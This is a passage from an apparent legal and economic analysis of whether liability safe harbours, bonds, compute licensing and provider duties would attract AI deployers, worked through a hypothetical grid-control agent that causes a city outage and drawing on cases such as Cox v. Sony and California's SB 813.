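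When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. They can divide the cost among themselves by contract, and a manufacturer may agree not to seek reimbursement from a small company whose software it used. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A contractor that builds its agent on an exempt open-source model may therefore have nobody to share the cost with, and would gain more from protection against liability than a contractor with a wealthy supplier.

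The directive is less clear about compute providers. A digital service can count as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls how the service is integrated. Courts have not yet decided whether rented computing power qualifies.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, takes a similar approach to modified products. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harms that include property damage and financial loss. The draft would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it.

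A contractor that retrained the model on local grid data might therefore take on a developer's liability, while a competitor that used the same model unchanged would not. The added liability would give the first contractor a stronger reason to join a compute regime. It would also discourage retraining that could make the agent safer, unless the regime protected contractors that tested their changes.

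The draft applies joint and several liability when the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, and it makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. An indemnity could well remain enforceable, because it leaves the victim's rights intact and only changes which company ultimately pays. The draft had not been formally introduced in Congress when Barnes & Thornburg described it on 24 March, so it is a poor basis for predicting what a deployer will owe.

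### Duties for compute providers

Most proposals would give compute providers duties towards the state but would not make them pay for their customers' accidents. Heim and colleagues describe four roles, modelled partly on what governments already require of banks and airlines. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store data on how much computing each customer used, which could help investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their activities, such as whether a deployed system has the licence it needs. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers that broke the rules.

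Each role suggests a narrow form of liability. If the residents voted to halt the grid agent and the provider ignored a valid order to cut it off, the provider could fairly owe damages for the harm that followed. It would be paying for its own failure to act when it could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. However, Heim and colleagues concentrate on frontier systems, and the enforcement role would have to cover much smaller workloads to be useful to a city.

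Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out the verification role in more detail. Their scheme borrows from banking rules against money laundering and has four parts:

- The government sets a threshold in total computing operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill, and reviews it regularly.
- Providers identify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report those that match a high-risk profile.
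- The Commerce Department builds the capacity to design and enforce the scheme together with industry.
- The United States persuades other countries to adopt compatible rules.

Providers would also have to cooperate to limit evasion, since a customer could otherwise split a large training run among several of them. Egan and Heim's scheme excludes the computing used to run finished models, so the contractor's provider would have had nothing to report.

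California nearly enacted something similar. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This shutdown duty resembles the halt in a compute licence. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, has no equivalent.

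### The American rules on cloud customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep the records for at least two years after an account closes, and report foreign customers' training of certain large models. The rule would stop applying to an account once the provider had established that the customer and its owners were American. As far as public records show, the department has not made the rule final. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports, but the identity checks rest on an order he signed in January 2021.

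Export controls have since brought back customer checks. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient screened its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips going to foreign data centres that provide computing equivalent to more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

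WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the duty falls on anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. Chip suppliers must also find out about their customers' customers. If a foreign data centre won't or can't supply enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that, even without that presumption, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of a violation.

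The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. WilmerHale notes that the export-control bureau used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed.

A provider that skipped its customer checks could face government penalties and still owe the clinic nothing. Export controls are meant to protect national security, and American courts usually treat a breach of a statute as evidence of negligence only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to want protection from those penalties, but hardly changes what the contractor can expect to pay.

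### The case against provider liability

Privacy groups objected to the 2024 proposal even though it only required checks and reports. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's summary of its comments, warned that American customers would also have to prove their status. It also argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers from handing over some of the required subscriber information without a subpoena or other legal process. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold most of the information needed for oversight, and that this information need not include confidential code or data.

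Their reply works for record keeping but is weaker for liability. A provider that might owe $40 million for a customer's mistake would want to inspect the customer's code, records and safety tests before renting them compute. Making providers pay for harm would encourage the intrusive monitoring that Heim and colleagues designed their scheme to avoid.

Providers' limited knowledge also weakens the incentive. Suppose a provider has 1,000 similar customers, one of which runs an agent with a 2% chance of causing $40 million of harm. If the provider is strictly liable and can't identify that customer, it will add $800 to everyone's bill to cover the expected loss of $800,000. The dangerous customer pays the same $800 however careful it is, so the charge gives it no reason to take more care.

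Asking customers for more information may not solve this. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected cloud companies to rely on customers' own reports about matters such as safety testing and past security breaches, and doubted whether the resulting information would let officials judge the risk. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which can prove facts about a workload without revealing its contents, will eventually help. Until then, lawmakers could limit a provider's liability to cases where it received a specific warning and did nothing. However, how much a supplier's knowledge should count is disputed, as the Supreme Court copyright case *Cox v. Sony* shows.

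Customers may also move abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that after the United States restricted chip sales to China, several Southeast Asian countries rose quickly among importers of advanced chips, and data centres there rented computing to Chinese companies. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The November rule tries to solve the problem by covering American technology in other countries. Egan and Heim add that cloud access is easier to control than exported hardware, which nobody can recall, because a provider can suspend a customer at any time.

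The Southeast Asian case shows what companies will do when they can't buy chips at all. It is weaker evidence of how customers would respond to a somewhat higher price, since they might stay for speed, reliability or data-protection rules. Moving offshore also matters less when the deployer pays the damages. A contractor that moves its agent to chips in Malaysia escapes an American provider's checks, but the power still goes out in the same city, and the clinic can sue the contractor there.

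## Testing whether liability outside the regime is real

The clinic's right to sue matters to the contractor only if a lawsuit is likely to cost the contractor money. If it isn't, no safe harbour will attract the contractor. Chandra and colleagues assume this liability is real without testing it.

### The steps between harm and payment

In the base example, the contractor has a 50% chance of having to pay after its agent causes serious harm. Before it pays anything, someone has to sue, the court has to find that the contractor owed the victims a duty and broke it, the victims have to prove that this caused their loss, and no statute may block the claim. If each of these four steps has an independent 75% chance of going the victims' way, they win only 32% of the time, just above the 31% at which the contractor joins. If the chance is 74% per step, they win 30% of the time and the contractor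 stays out.

The need to show a duty of care can defeat a negligence claim after a power cut. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. He bought electricity for his flat from Consolidated Edison, but his landlord bought it for the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court held that the utility owed him no duty for an injury in the shared part of the building, although a jury in another case had found it grossly negligent. The court wanted to limit liability for a city-wide blackout. A grid contractor with no contract with the residents could similarly argue that it owed them no duty. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the clinic could claim for its medicines, but a shop that lost a day's sales probably couldn't claim for them.

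The clinic can easily show that its power went off, but to prove that carelessness was the cause, it needs the contractor's records of what the agent knew and why it chose that block. A court can't order the contractor to hand over logs it never kept. Licensed chips would record which model ran and how much computing it did, so a contractor that joins creates evidence that a contractor outside may not have, which could be a reason to stay out. If legislators required every deployer to keep good logs, and this raised the chance of having to pay from 30% to 50%, the contractor's expected liability outside would rise from $2.4 million to $4 million without any change in the damages.

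Whether victims sue depends on how the loss is spread. If the $40 million outage cost 400,000 residents $100 each, none would hire a lawyer, and the contractor would have little to fear unless a court let them sue as a group. A clinic that lost $2 million would probably sue, or its insurer would pay the claim and then sue the contractor to recover the money. Chandra and colleagues restrict their scheme to agents whose harm someone can credibly confirm, and exclude harm that is diffuse, delayed or contested. Courts struggle with the same kinds of harm, so liability outside the regime is also weakest there.

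A statute or regulation can shield a defendant from damages even when victims could prove their case. Besides the protections for cities, many American states let utilities limit their liability for outages in their approved terms of service, often with an exception for gross negligence. A contractor that runs the grid on a utility's behalf would want to know whether it shares that protection before joining the regime for the protection it offers.

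### When the deployer can't pay

A company that loses in court may be unable to pay the judgment. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million.

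In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes a loss of ℓ, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)ℓ

Under strict liability, an injurer that cares only about its average wealth minimises x + p(x)y instead if its assets y are smaller than ℓ. It therefore takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough, it takes none.

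Shavell finds that negligence reduces this problem, because an injurer that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. Suppose the contractor has only $15 million and could halve a 2% chance of a $40 million outage by spending $200,000 to check its building records. Under strict liability, the check reduces its expected liability by 1% of $15 million, or $150,000, so it skips the check. Under negligence, the check removes its entire expected liability of $300,000, so it pays for the check. On these figures, the check is worthwhile for any contractor with more than $10 million under negligence, but only for one with more than $20 million under strict liability.

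A careful contractor also has less reason to join under a negligence rule. If it trusts courts to recognise good care, it can stay outside the regime, pay $200,000 for the check and owe no damages. A safe harbour would then protect it only from mistakes by the court or its own staff.

For the base example, low assets reduce the amount at stake. The agent may cause $400 million of harm, but a contractor with $100 million can lose only $100 million. At a 2% chance of harm and a 50% chance of having to pay, its expected liability is $1 million, and joining still costs $2.45 million. The contractor does better outside if it has less than $245 million. The amount depends on how likely it is to have to pay:

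| Chance of having to pay after harm | Assets above which the contractor joins |
|---|---|
| 100% | $122.5 million |
| 75% | $163 million |
| 50% | $245 million |
| 31% | $395 million |
| 25% | It never joins, because the harm is only $400 million |

Reducing the bond would not be enough to attract some small contractors. For a contractor that earns $10 million from its agent, the chance of refusal alone has an expected cost of $1 million. That is at least as much as the expected liability of any contractor with $100 million or less, so such a company would stay out even if the regime required no bond. The safe harbour therefore tends to fail to attract small companies, whose victims are the least likely to receive full compensation.

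A large company can also limit its liability by operating through a subsidiary with few assets. If the $400 million contractor ran the agent through a subsidiary that owned $30 million, its expected liability would fall from $4 million to $300,000. Courts can hold a parent company liable if it abuses this arrangement, but they do so sparingly. The subsidiary caps the company's liability without a licence or vote, and it could cost far less than joining the regime. Unless the law closes off this option, the regime has to offer something better.

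Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers two ways to address companies escaping liability because they can't pay damages. Legislators could require anyone who runs a grid agent to own a minimum amount of assets or to carry liability insurance. Either rule could improve companies' decisions about whether to run a risky agent, but it could also exclude small companies that ought to operate. If the rule applied outside the compute regime, it would restore much of the exposure to liability that makes a safe harbour worth having.

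### What insurance does to the comparison

Without such a requirement, companies with few assets have little reason to insure. In Shavell's 1986 example, if a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. The contractor with $100 million faces the same problem. Full cover, priced to match the risk, would cost it at least $4 million a period but save it an expected loss of $1 million. It might still buy cover if it feared bankruptcy, but Shavell shows that even a cautious company buys none if its assets are low enough.

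Insurance a company already has can weaken the safe harbour's incentive to join. Suppose the contractor's general policy would pay $300 million of the $400 million, and the premium is the same whether or not the agent has a licence. The contractor's own expected liability falls to $1 million, so it stays out. If the premium reflected the risk, the contractor would pay more for an unlicensed agent and would again have a reason to join.

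What insurers can observe also affects safety. Shavell finds that when insurers can observe how careful a company is, companies either buy no cover or buy full cover and take the right amount of care. When insurers can't, the companies that insure buy partial cover and generally take the wrong amount of care. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a contractor has put certain switches out of the agent's reach, but would find it much harder to judge how attentively the contractor's staff supervise the agent at night.

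### A safe harbour that may have lost its purpose

American copyright law offers a recent example of what happens to a safe harbour when the liability it protects against shrinks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects internet companies that meet certain conditions, including having a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, from liability for their customers' copyright infringement. As in a voluntary compute regime, a company can decline the protection and defend any lawsuits without it.

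Cox Communications, an internet provider, had a policy of cutting off subscribers who infringed copyright but hardly used it. Over two years it received at least 163,148 infringement notices and cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. In the same period it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, the law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. In 2018 an appeals court held that Cox did not qualify for the DMCA's protection.

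Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. American copyright law lets a successful plaintiff choose damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. For the 10,017 works in the case, damages could range from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. The appeals court upheld only part of the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages, which Cox said could have cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

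On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Copyright owners can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service had no other substantial use. Knowing that particular customers would probably infringe again is not enough. Cox therefore owed nothing, even though it had failed to meet the conditions of the safe harbour.

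Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She wrote that it "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet providers no longer faced a realistic risk of liability, whatever they did about infringement. According to Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026), she also pointed out that Cox's own lawyer had conceded that the provision would have no effect under such a rule.

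The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability". It also pointed out that, under the Act, failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a company's other defences. This answers the legal question of what the Copyright Act allows well, but it doesn't address Sotomayor's point about incentives, since a defence has little value to a company that nobody can successfully sue.

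In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) defend the ruling on different grounds. They argue that Congress wanted to give internet companies certainty while courts worked out the rules for a new technology, and never meant the DMCA to settle who was liable. On that view, the safe harbour served its purpose even if providers like Cox no longer need it. They also think it may still matter to companies that host users' material, because it is unclear what counts as intent when a host ignores a specific warning.

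### Why lawyers still recommend compliance

Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most companies will keep following the DMCA. Its safe harbour also covers claims that a company itself infringed copyright, which the ruling didn't affect. A copyright owner may also argue that the ruling doesn't protect a company because it encouraged infringement. Compliance is fairly cheap, and a company that complies is much more likely to get a lawsuit dismissed early.

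These reasons apply less well to the contractor. Joining a compute regime costs it $2.45 million and exposes it to a residents' vote. An early dismissal is also worth less to a company that seldom faces claims than to an internet company that receives thousands of complaints a year. If defending an outage case cost $10 million and the chance of serious harm were 2% per period, avoiding that expense would be worth at most $200,000 per period.

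The comparison has legal limits too. *Cox* concerns one company's liability for another's copyright infringement. The Copyright Act doesn't mention this kind of liability, which courts developed themselves. The contractor's liability for using its own agent carelessly falls under ordinary negligence, which the ruling doesn't change. The nearest equivalent to Cox in the power cut is the compute provider, which supplies a general service and may learn that a customer is misusing it. If the clinic sued the provider for ignoring a warning, the provider would cite *Cox* by analogy. The clinic could reply with Ochoa's criticism that the majority treated a continuing service like a product sold once, although a service provider can cut off a customer it knows is causing harm.

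The case is better evidence about incentives than about AI law. A single court decision reduced the liability behind an established safe harbour without changing the safe harbour itself. The Congressional Research Service suggests that if companies stop complying, Congress could define secondary liability in the Copyright Act or make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. Designers of a compute regime would similarly have to restore the liability or stop relying on voluntary membership. It is still unknown whether internet companies will stop complying. Lawyers gave their advice in the weeks after the ruling, but it will take longer to see what their clients do.

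### What made polluters report themselves

Environmental regulation provides evidence of the choices companies actually make. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy in 1995. Under the policy, the EPA reduces or waives civil penalties for violations if a company finds them in its own audits, reports them, and corrects them within 60 days, according to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*. A company that does not report a violation may escape punishment, or may face the full penalty if an inspector finds it. The contractor has a similar choice between a smaller certain cost and a larger uncertain one.

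Jodi Short and Michael Toffel built a dataset on the programme to find out which facilities reported themselves. Facilities were more likely to report if the agency had singled them out for closer scrutiny, or had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger and more prominent facilities were also more likely to report. The promise of lower penalties was the same across the country, so it can't explain these differences. Short and Toffel concluded that regulators must spend heavily on enforcement to get companies to take part.

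Short and Toffel also compared two kinds of protection under state law. They found some evidence that facilities reported more where the law gave them immunity for doing so, but no evidence that a legal privilege to keep audit documents secret had any effect. A compute regime that offered confidentiality without reducing liability might therefore attract few members, although audit documents are only roughly comparable to records from chips.

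The comparison between facilities is imperfect because the EPA doesn't choose its inspections at random, and facilities under scrutiny may have had more violations to report. The threat was also a government penalty, which doesn't depend on a victim finding a lawyer. Still, the pattern fits the participation condition because companies responded where being caught seemed more likely.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) suggests that companies did not report significant violations under the policy because the terms were a bad deal for them. The equivalent in a compute regime would be members registering many low-risk agents while running the dangerous ones on ordinary chips. This is a reason to look at what members bring into the regime as well as how many there are. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examines the related question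 of whether a company that reports itself is policing itself effectively.

### What AI companies risk in late 2026

Lawsuits over AI can be expensive for the companies behind it, but most have involved harms unlike a power cut. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That case concerned the company's own copying while collecting training data, so neither *Cox* nor a safe harbour for deployed agents would protect companies from such claims. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families who blamed chatbots for harm to teenagers, including suicides. Consumer chatbots are also outside the scope that Chandra and colleagues set.

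A verdict against Tesla is closer to the contractor's situation because it concerned software that controlled a machine. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury held Tesla only one-third responsible for the crash, but $200 million of the award was punitive damages. Such damages could make the contractor's exposure larger than the harm its agent caused. But Tesla designed the car as well as the software, had plenty of money, and faced a claim for a death, which courts handle more readily than thousands of small losses from an outage.

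The clearest ruling against a company that used AI but did not develop it is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice that its website chatbot gave about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision supports the idea that deployers are responsible for their systems, but few companies would accept a licensing regime to avoid losses of that size.

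Insurers' behaviour suggests that they take the risk of larger losses seriously. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI. If the contractor's insurer adopted one, and the grid agent relied on a language model, the contractor would lose the $300 million of cover in the earlier example and have a reason to join the regime. For a contractor with few assets, an exclusion could have the opposite effect, because victims' lawyers often look to insurance for payment and may decide that a company without it isn't worth suing.

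Chip suppliers and cloud companies have good reason to value a safe harbour from export enforcement, because the penalties for breaking export controls are large. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design tools, agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. But a city contractor that runs its agent on chips in its own country has almost no exposure to such penalties.

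Congress may widen liability, but it had not done so by early October 2026. According to Law360, the senators who called for civil and criminal liability on 30 September argued that it would give makers and users of advanced models more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would complicate the bargain, because a cap on damages doesn't protect anyone from prosecution. A week later, a House Democrat released a draft that matches Trahan's CLAIM Act (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, but the bargain with the city excludes those risks.

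Some proposals would instead reduce liability, including Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect AI developers from certain claims. A deployer deciding today can't assume that its exposure will grow.

On this evidence, the 50% in the base example is a guess, and probably too high for a power cut. The risk of liability is most believable for a wealthy company whose agent injures identifiable people or damages their property. It is doubtful for small companies, public bodies with immunity, and losses spread thinly over a whole city. A regulator planning a safe harbour could ask likely members what they now pay for liability cover, and what their policies exclude, before promising them relief.

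### Whether legal uncertainty is enough

Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that uncertainty about the outcome in court is enough to give companies a reason to join, even if they don't expect to lose. The DMCA gives this argument some support, if Cotropia and Gibson are right that its purpose was to protect companies while the law was unsettled. Cox owed $1 billion after the verdict against it and later owed nothing, though the facts had not changed, which shows how much can depend on an open legal question.

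Suppose the contractor thinks courts will settle on either a strict approach, which gives victims a 60% chance of making it pay, or a lenient one, which gives them a 10% chance. If both are equally likely, the average chance is 35%, the contractor's expected liability is $2.8 million, and it joins. A contractor that worried about the worst case would join even if the average were somewhat lower.

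But uncertainty attracts members only until a court resolves it. If the court chose the lenient approach, the contractor's expected liability would fall to $800,000 and it would leave when its licence expired, so the regime would keep its members only if the court chose the strict approach. Longer memberships would delay the losses, but they would also make joining less attractive, because the contractor would be giving up the chance to leave after a favourable ruling.

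A contractor that stays outside the regime until the law settles could still owe damages for an outage in the meantime, because American courts usually apply a new ruling to events that happened before it. An unresolved lawsuit therefore gives a deployer more reason to join now than a bill that would cover only later harm.

### Reputation, city contracts and insurers

Besides fearing damages, a contractor may join because it could lose future customers after an outage, even if no court orders it to pay. Short and Toffel's finding about prominent facilities is consistent with this, although a large facility may also attract more inspectors.

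Reputation has to be worth a lot to make up for weak liability. With a 25% chance of having to pay, the contractor's expected liability is $2 million, which is $450,000 too little to make it join. Suppose an outage would also lose it the same amount of future business whether or not it had joined. Joining lowers its chance of causing an outage from 2% to 0.9%, once the chance of refusal is included, so the lost business would have to be worth about $41 million to close the gap. That is plausible for a company that sells grid software to many cities but unlikely for one with a single customer. Membership might also soften the public's reaction to an outage, but residents who found out that it limited their compensation could react worse.

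Procurement is much more powerful. If the city refused to hire any contractor that stayed outside the regime, the contractor would earn nothing by staying out, and it expects $7.55 million from joining. It would join even if nobody could sue it. It would also join without the safe harbour, because it would still expect to earn $7.2 million with ordinary liability and no bond. A city with that much bargaining power doesn't need to offer a cap on damages, which would come at its residents' expense. But procurement only affects companies that sell to public bodies or to other customers willing to insist on membership, so it doesn't cover an agent that a company runs for its own purposes.

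Insurers could make membership a condition of cover, or charge members less. They could do this well if data from licensed chips helped them tell careful contractors from careless ones. But a company buys liability insurance because it thinks someone might sue and win, and Shavell's results show that it buys less when it has little to lose. Insurers can turn the threat of damages into a regular bill that managers notice, but they can't replace that threat where it doesn't exist unless a customer or a statute requires the insurance.

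## Choosing the form and size of the protection

If a deployer faces real liability, the designers of a regime must decide how much of it to remove. Generous protection attracts deployers, but it leaves accident victims with less compensation and gives deployers less reason to prevent accidents, because they pay less when one happens. The grid contractor's figures show how badly the aim of attracting deployers can conflict with compensating victims and preventing accidents.

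### What each form is worth

Suppose the contractor has joined on the terms of the base example. It has a 90% chance of being authorised and, if authorised, a 1% chance of causing $400 million of harm. Without protection, it would have a 50% chance of having to pay for that harm. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care might cut the 50% to 30%, and an affirmative defence might cut it to 10%, because the contractor could usually prove that it had met the conditions. The 30% and 10% are guesses, like the other figures in the example. Only the cap involves a bond, which costs $1 million to post.

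| Protection | Contractor's expected payoff | Expected harm left uncompensated | What the contractor saves in payments if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.2 million | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | $7.92 million | $2.52 million | $0.54 million |
| Cap of $50 million, paid from a bond | $7.55 million | $3.15 million | $0.225 million |
| Affirmative defence | $8.64 million | $3.24 million | $0.18 million |
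| Immunity | $9 million | $3.6 million | Nothing |

The contractor expects $6 million outside the regime, so it would join in every row, even the first. The assumed fall in risk from 2% to 1% is enough to justify joining. Protection changes the decision only if joining lowers the risk by less than about a sixth. If joining did not reduce the risk, an unprotected contractor would expect $5.4 million inside and would stay out. Any of the four forms of protection would then lead it to join, but victims would bear at least $5 million of uncompensated harm, compared with $4 million if it stayed out.

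The cap does surprisingly badly compared with the presumption. It earns the contractor less, leaves more harm uncompensated and gives the contractor less than half the incentive to take care. The $1 million posting cost, which benefits nobody in the example, explains much of the difference. On average, both sides do better with the presumption if it leaves victims a 12.5% to 40% chance of winning.

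These averages omit two advantages of a bond. Victims can collect it without a long lawsuit, and the contractor knows the most it can lose. With a presumption or an affirmative defence, the contractor would still owe $400 million if the court rejected its case, so a contractor that feared bankruptcy might prefer the cap.

The forms also differ in the care they encourage. An affirmative defence rewards the contractor for meeting the listed conditions and keeping the records to prove it, but not for doing anything more. If the list doesn't mention out-of-date building records, the contractor can ignore them. Under a presumption, victims can still show that a careful company would have checked them, so the contractor also has to think about risks that aren't on the list.

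### A bond large enough to make care pay

Even if victims receive the whole $50 million bond, $350 million of their $400 million in harm goes uncompensated. The same gap weakens the contractor's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose it could halve the 1% risk by spending $1 million on staff who approve every disconnection, and it has to hire them before residents vote. Hiring them would benefit society because they would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm, but they would save the contractor only $225,000 in expected bond payments, so it doesn't hire them. Capping liability at the bond makes a company with $400 million behave like one with $50 million, which is the problem Shavell found in companies that can't pay their debts.

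A bond of at least about $222 million would correct this by making the staff worth their cost to the contractor. If posting that bond still cost only $1 million, the contractor would expect to earn $6 million by joining, no more than it earns by staying out. If the posting cost rose in proportion to the bond, the contractor would expect to earn only about $2.6 million by joining. The largest bond it would accept on those terms is about $103 million, less than half the amount needed to make the staff worthwhile.

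Making forfeiture depend on fault almost closes the gap. If the contractor lost its bond only when it had skipped the precaution, a bond of about $111 million would persuade it to hire the staff, but it would accept one of at most $100 million. However, someone would have to judge fault correctly after each accident, and the victims of a careful contractor would get nothing.

The contractor might also have hired the staff without joining the regime. If the staff could halve the 2% risk there too, the contractor would spend $1 million on them to save $2 million in expected damages, and would expect to earn $7 million. It would earn more by joining with a $50 million bond and dismissing them. Expected harm would then fall only slightly, from $4 million to $3.6 million, while the uncompensated part would rise from $2 million to $3.15 million. A cap can therefore hurt the victims of a company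 that was already careful.

A regime can avoid this by writing the precaution into the conditions. If the contractor has to employ the staff to keep its cap, it expects to earn $6.775 million with a $50 million bond. That is more than $6 million but less than the $7 million it could earn outside the regime with the same staff. The size of the bond matters much less once the conditions secure the precaution. Lowering it to $40 million would raise the contractor's expected earnings to just over $7 million and reduce victims' expected compensation by only $45,000.

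The contractor may still be tempted to save the $1 million and hope that nobody notices. If it loses the cap, and so risks everything it owns, only when investigators discover the breach, it will cheat unless it expects them to do so after at least about half of all accidents.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California legislators tried several of these forms in one bill. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered near-immunity in March 2025 and became law in September 2026 with almost no protection left.

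Under the 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, much as the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed. A certificate in force at the time of an injury would have given defendants an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the defence would have covered developers, deployers and end users, even if they had been negligent.

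A certificate for its agent would have suited the contractor better than a compute regime. The contractor would have had almost nothing to fear from residents' claims, so it would have gained very little from a licence, a bond and a vote. Legislators who offer two safe harbours can expect companies to choose the one with the easier conditions.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected mainly that the defence would make developers and deployers less careful. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from either the company or the developer. A deployer would also have had a reason not to examine a certified product, because a court can't find that it intended a danger it never discovered. Developers would have had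 little financial reason to look for new risks once they had a certificate. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, since the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation.

A coalition of advocacy groups added that a developer would have kept its defence even after its certifier began withdrawing the certificate. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that the defence was unnecessary. A company that follows a good safety standard can already present that as evidence of reasonable care, and they saw no reason for victims to lose their claims if the standard is poor.

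The sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier. McNerney wanted independent experts to write standards that could keep up with the technology without burdening developers with red tape. A group of academics and civil society experts supported him, similarly arguing that traditional agencies struggle to regulate technology that changes so fast. Their argument supports private certification more than it supports immunity. The case for immunity is that certification was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to seek it. The committee thought that gaining the trust of customers and government buyers might be a sufficient reason.

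The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, both opposed the bill despite the protection it offered. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no clear meaning, and both groups objected to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. Trade associations oppose bills for many reasons, but these complaints suggest that companies value protection less when they can't tell how to qualify for it.

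In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. This presumption would have favoured the company, whereas the European directive's presumption of defect favours the injured person. Only developers would have been protected, but the bill defined them to include anyone who developed an AI application. A contractor that built its own grid agent around another company's model would therefore have qualified, but a city that only used the agent would not.

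This presumption was weak because the amendment let victims overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That is close to what they would have had to produce anyway, since the injured party in an ordinary negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The fall from 50% to 30% in the table is probably too large for a presumption of this kind.

By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. The new version created a state commission to designate the certifiers, called independent verification organisations. Fathom defends the design in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) by comparing it to accounting standards and green-building certificates. Neither of these normally blocks a negligence claim. TechNet's objection that the framework "lacks clear incentives" supports the argument for a reward,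 though TechNet had also opposed the version with the largest reward.

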